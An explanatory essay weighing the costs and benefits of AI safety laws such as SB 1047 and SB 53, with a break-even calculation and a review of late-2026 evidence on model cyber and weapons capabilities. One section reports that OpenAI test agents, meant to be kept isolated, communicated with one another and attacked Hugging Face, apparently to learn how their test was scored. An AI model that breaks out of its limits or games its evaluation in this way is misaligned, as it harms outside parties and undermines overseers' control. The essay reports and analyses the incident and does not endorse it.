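Dean Ball argued for waiting in Hyperdimensional, after the August 2024 amendments to SB 1047. He accepted that AI might become so dangerous that releasing models without government-mandated testing would be wildly irresponsible, and wrote that this could happen within a month or in ten years. But he did not think it had happened yet, and he believed that "public policy should react to known facts." He promised to update his views if new evidence appeared.

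Ball conceded that if the dangers were real, the amended bill would be among the lightest ways to reduce them. He thought the bill would be reasonable in that case and a mistake otherwise. This is almost the reverse of the supporters' argument that the bill would impose little burden if the dangers were imaginary.

Ball's main worries about SB 1047 had little to do with test results. He credited the software industry's success to its freedom to launch products without permission and to the liability waivers that protect open-source developers. He asked readers to imagine a 1984 law that made computer manufacturers responsible for any major harm people did with a computer. The comparison leaves out SB 1047's standard of reasonable care, though Ball feared that courts would end up applying something close to strict liability. In either case, a company could start to worry about such a law on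 the day it passed, so the point that a harmless model would trigger few duties doesn't answer his objection.

A better reply from supporters is that requiring companies to test their models and publish the results would produce some of the missing evidence. Without that requirement, a legislature that waits for known facts depends on what companies choose to reveal, and the first clear evidence could be a disaster. This is a much stronger argument for testing and disclosure than for new liability.

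Sometimes even the company that built the model does not know the probability. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its unreleased model Astra. Less than four weeks later, further tests convinced OpenAI that Astra had them. The company had already delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards. If the later tests had found no such capabilities, OpenAI would have lost some of that time guarding against a danger that did not exist.

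### Where a law breaks even

A critic who grants that the harm is possible can compare the law's cost with the harm it would prevent. Suppose, for illustration, that:

- a developer spends $1.5 million a year on fixed duties, which is The Future Society's estimate for one model
- the harm would cost $500 million, the minimum for a damaging cyberattack under SB 1047
- the law reduces the probability of the harm by a fifth

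If p is the yearly probability of the harm without the law, the law breaks even when:

0.2 × p × $500 million = $1.5 million

This gives p = 0.015, or about 1 in 67. At any lower probability, the law costs more than it saves.

The break-even probability depends heavily on the assumptions. If the law halves the probability instead, it breaks even at 0.6 percent. If compliance costs $9 million, the top of Nathan Calvin's range for a $100 million model, it breaks even at 9 percent. For a $10 billion attack like NotPetya, it breaks even at 0.075 percent, or about 1 in 1,300, under the original assumptions.

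This calculation helps someone who has no idea how likely the harm is, because they only need to decide whether the probability is above or below 1.5 percent. That is still a hard judgment, but it is easier than coming up with an exact probability.

So far the example includes only fixed duties. Now suppose that, without the law, a dangerous model has a 1 in 10 chance of causing the harm in a given year, and a harmless model has none. The tests are always right, and when they find a danger the developer must spend $5 million on extra safeguards.

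| Chance that the model is dangerous | Developer's expected cost | Expected harm prevented | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $1.5 million | $0 | −$1.5 million |
| 10% | $2.0 million | $1.0 million | −$1.0 million |
| 30% | $3.0 million | $3.0 million | $0 |
| 50% | $4.0 million | $5.0 million | $1.0 million |
| 100% | $6.5 million | $10.0 million | $3.5 million |

The law now breaks even when the model has a 30 percent chance of being dangerous, twice the earlier figure, which means a 3 percent chance of the harm. If the safeguards cost more than $10 million, the law would never break even. Even if the model were certain to be dangerous, the chance of losing $500 million would be 1 in 10, and reducing that chance by a fifth is worth only $10 million. With a $10 billion harm, the same reduction would be worth $200 million and would justify much more expensive safeguards.

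The example leaves out deaths, which are the main reason for these laws. If a life is valued at $10 million, 50 deaths equal all the property damage in the example. It also leaves out the possibility of a far larger disaster, which could dominate the calculation even if very unlikely. Among the laws' downsides, it omits what users lose when a developer delays a model or keeps its weights private, and what taxpayers spend on enforcement. It also omits court-awarded damages to victims, but mostly because they move money from one party to another.

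The least certain number is the one-fifth reduction in the probability of a catastrophe. No one seems to have measured how much any of these laws lowers that probability, and Ball was not confident that SB 1047 would make AI safer at all. If the reduction is zero, the law fails to break even however likely a catastrophe is, so people who agree about the danger can still disagree about the law.

### Why the reassurance weakens as the risk grows

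In the table, the developer's expected cost is more than four times as high for a model that is certainly dangerous as for one that is certainly harmless. This is a problem for supporters, because their case for the law is strongest when a dangerous model is likely, which is also when the claim that the law will cost developers almost nothing is least true.

Supporters can say without contradiction that the risk is serious and that the law would cost little if it were not. But a supporter who thinks a dangerous model is likely does not expect the law to cost little. A developer could reasonably ask what the supporter expects the law to cost, rather than what it would cost if the supporter were wrong about the risk.

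A more candid version of the argument is that developers will pay a modest amount if the skeptics are right and considerably more if the skeptics are wrong, because the precautions will then be worth paying for. Gabriel Weil makes a similar point when he praises liability for scaling with risk. This is a good argument for the law, but it will not reassure a company that expects its next model to be dangerous.

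OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 1, 2026) describes the delays and restrictions that can follow when a developer finds a danger. After its AI agents attacked another company in July, OpenAI paused certain training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, and delayed a large training run for future versions until August 28. It also planned to limit early access to Astra's advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers, and it warned that extra safety checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work.

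The next models had tighter restrictions. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that the default limits on GPT-6.2, released in November, hamper some legitimate research into software flaws. It also said the new models were less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted cybersecurity tasks. The burden falls partly on customers, such as a hospital's security team that wants help finding weaknesses in its own network.

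OpenAI attributes its precautions to its own if-then commitments, the Preparedness Framework, rather than to state law. The precautions are therefore evidence of what a triggered duty might cost, but not of any cost SB 53 has added. OpenAI gives no dollar figure for the delays or restrictions.

### What the evidence showed in late 2026

#### Cyberattacks

Cyberattacks are the hardest danger for skeptics to call fictional. OpenAI rated Astra Critical under its framework, the first model it had rated that high. A model qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

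In expert-led tests, Astra broke through the defenses of a well-protected browser and combined several flaws to gain full control of a well-protected operating system. OpenAI rated its own model, and an alarming rating can also serve as advertising, but this one came with delays and restrictions that the company had good commercial reasons to avoid.

Later tests support the same conclusion. In November, OpenAI rated both GPT-6.2 models Critical for cybersecurity, according to their system card, the developer's published report on their abilities and risks, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, then tested GPT-6.2 Astra on a simulated company network. UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*, citing The Guardian, reports that the model succeeded in all 12 attempts. The fastest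 took a little over five hours and cost about $50.

The institute had turned off the model's safeguards against cyberattacks. The simulated network was also smaller and simpler than a real one, with no security staff watching for intruders, though Britain's National Cyber Security Centre thought it was probably better protected than many real company networks. The result shows a dangerous ability, but not that a criminal could get the same help from the public version. Skeptics can also point to Infobae's report that no model broke into a fully protected target and that the 15 hardest challenges remained unsolved.

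#### Biological and chemical weapons

The evidence on weapons is more mixed. In its Transparency Hub summary of the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic (2026) treats the model as having crossed the company's threshold for known weapons, meaning it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make one. Anthropic calls this treatment conservative. In its summary for a related model, Claude Mythos 5.1, it says it is difficult to be fully confident that any model has crossed this threshold.

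Anthropic concluded that Opus 5.5 had not crossed its higher threshold, which covers helping to develop new kinds of weapons. Experts who tested the model found that it struggled to produce original ideas and sometimes misrepresented research because it relied on papers' abstracts. It also made scientific errors that users outside the field did not notice. Such findings depend heavily on expert judgment. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside review of the same finding for the earlier model, points out how much that finding relied on human-intensive evaluations.

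The lower threshold shows how a cost can arise while the danger is still uncertain. Anthropic does not claim to know that Opus 5.5 could help an amateur make a weapon, but it runs filters that try to detect and block requests for such help in real time. If the model could not give this help, Anthropic is paying for filters that protect nobody from that danger. The company evidently prefers this to running no filters and being wrong about what the model can do.

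#### Loss of control

The July incident that led OpenAI to pause training involved a different danger, an AI system acting outside its developer's control. During a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the safety group Redwood Research went to OpenAI and published their findings on August 26. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had managed to communicate. About 700 joined the attack, and their main aim was apparently to learn how the test was scored.

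The investigators had to rely heavily on AI agents, which they said were often unreliable, to analyze more than a thousand very long transcripts. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, though the investigators said the report discloses any other removal that was important to their conclusions. Some details may therefore be wrong, but there is little doubt that the agents under investigation attacked a real company without permission.

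#### The skeptical reading

*Path to Astra*, Anthropic's summary and the METR report do not describe a mass-casualty event. The first two mostly concern what models can do in tests, and the third concerns an attack on a company's computers. A skeptic can fairly say that a large gap remains between these findings and the harms legislators wrote the laws to address.

Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* is perhaps the strongest current version of this view. Its two authors say they have no special expertise in AI. The essay argues that there is no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment, meaning actions that depart from what people intend, in commercially released models with reasonable safeguards. It attributes the Hugging Face attack to impossible tasks, a poorly secured test environment, safeguards that OpenAI had turned off, and training that had rewarded undetected cheating. It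 compares such tests to flights that push a prototype aircraft to its limits, and argues that people have drawn conclusions from them that go far beyond the test conditions.

This plausibly explains why the attack happened, but the aircraft comparison fits what happened next less well. Hugging Face was not part of the test, and a test flight that damages someone else's property is itself an accident. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the attack "a major warning shot."

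Even the Breakthrough Journal article accepts that governments, criminals and other groups can use AI to do terrible damage, and that software need not be autonomous to cause it. Much of what SB 1047 and SB 53 were written to prevent is misuse of this kind. The article's skepticism is mainly about human extinction and AI systems with wills of their own, so it gives little support to the view that an AI-assisted attack on a power grid is impossible.

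Given the evidence on cyberattacks, developers clearly can no longer assume that tests will find nothing. Someone with Ball's 2024 view could accept this and still doubt the value of a legal mandate, since OpenAI says it tested and delayed Astra under its own policy. But SB 53 was already in force by then, so it is hard to tell how much the law contributed.
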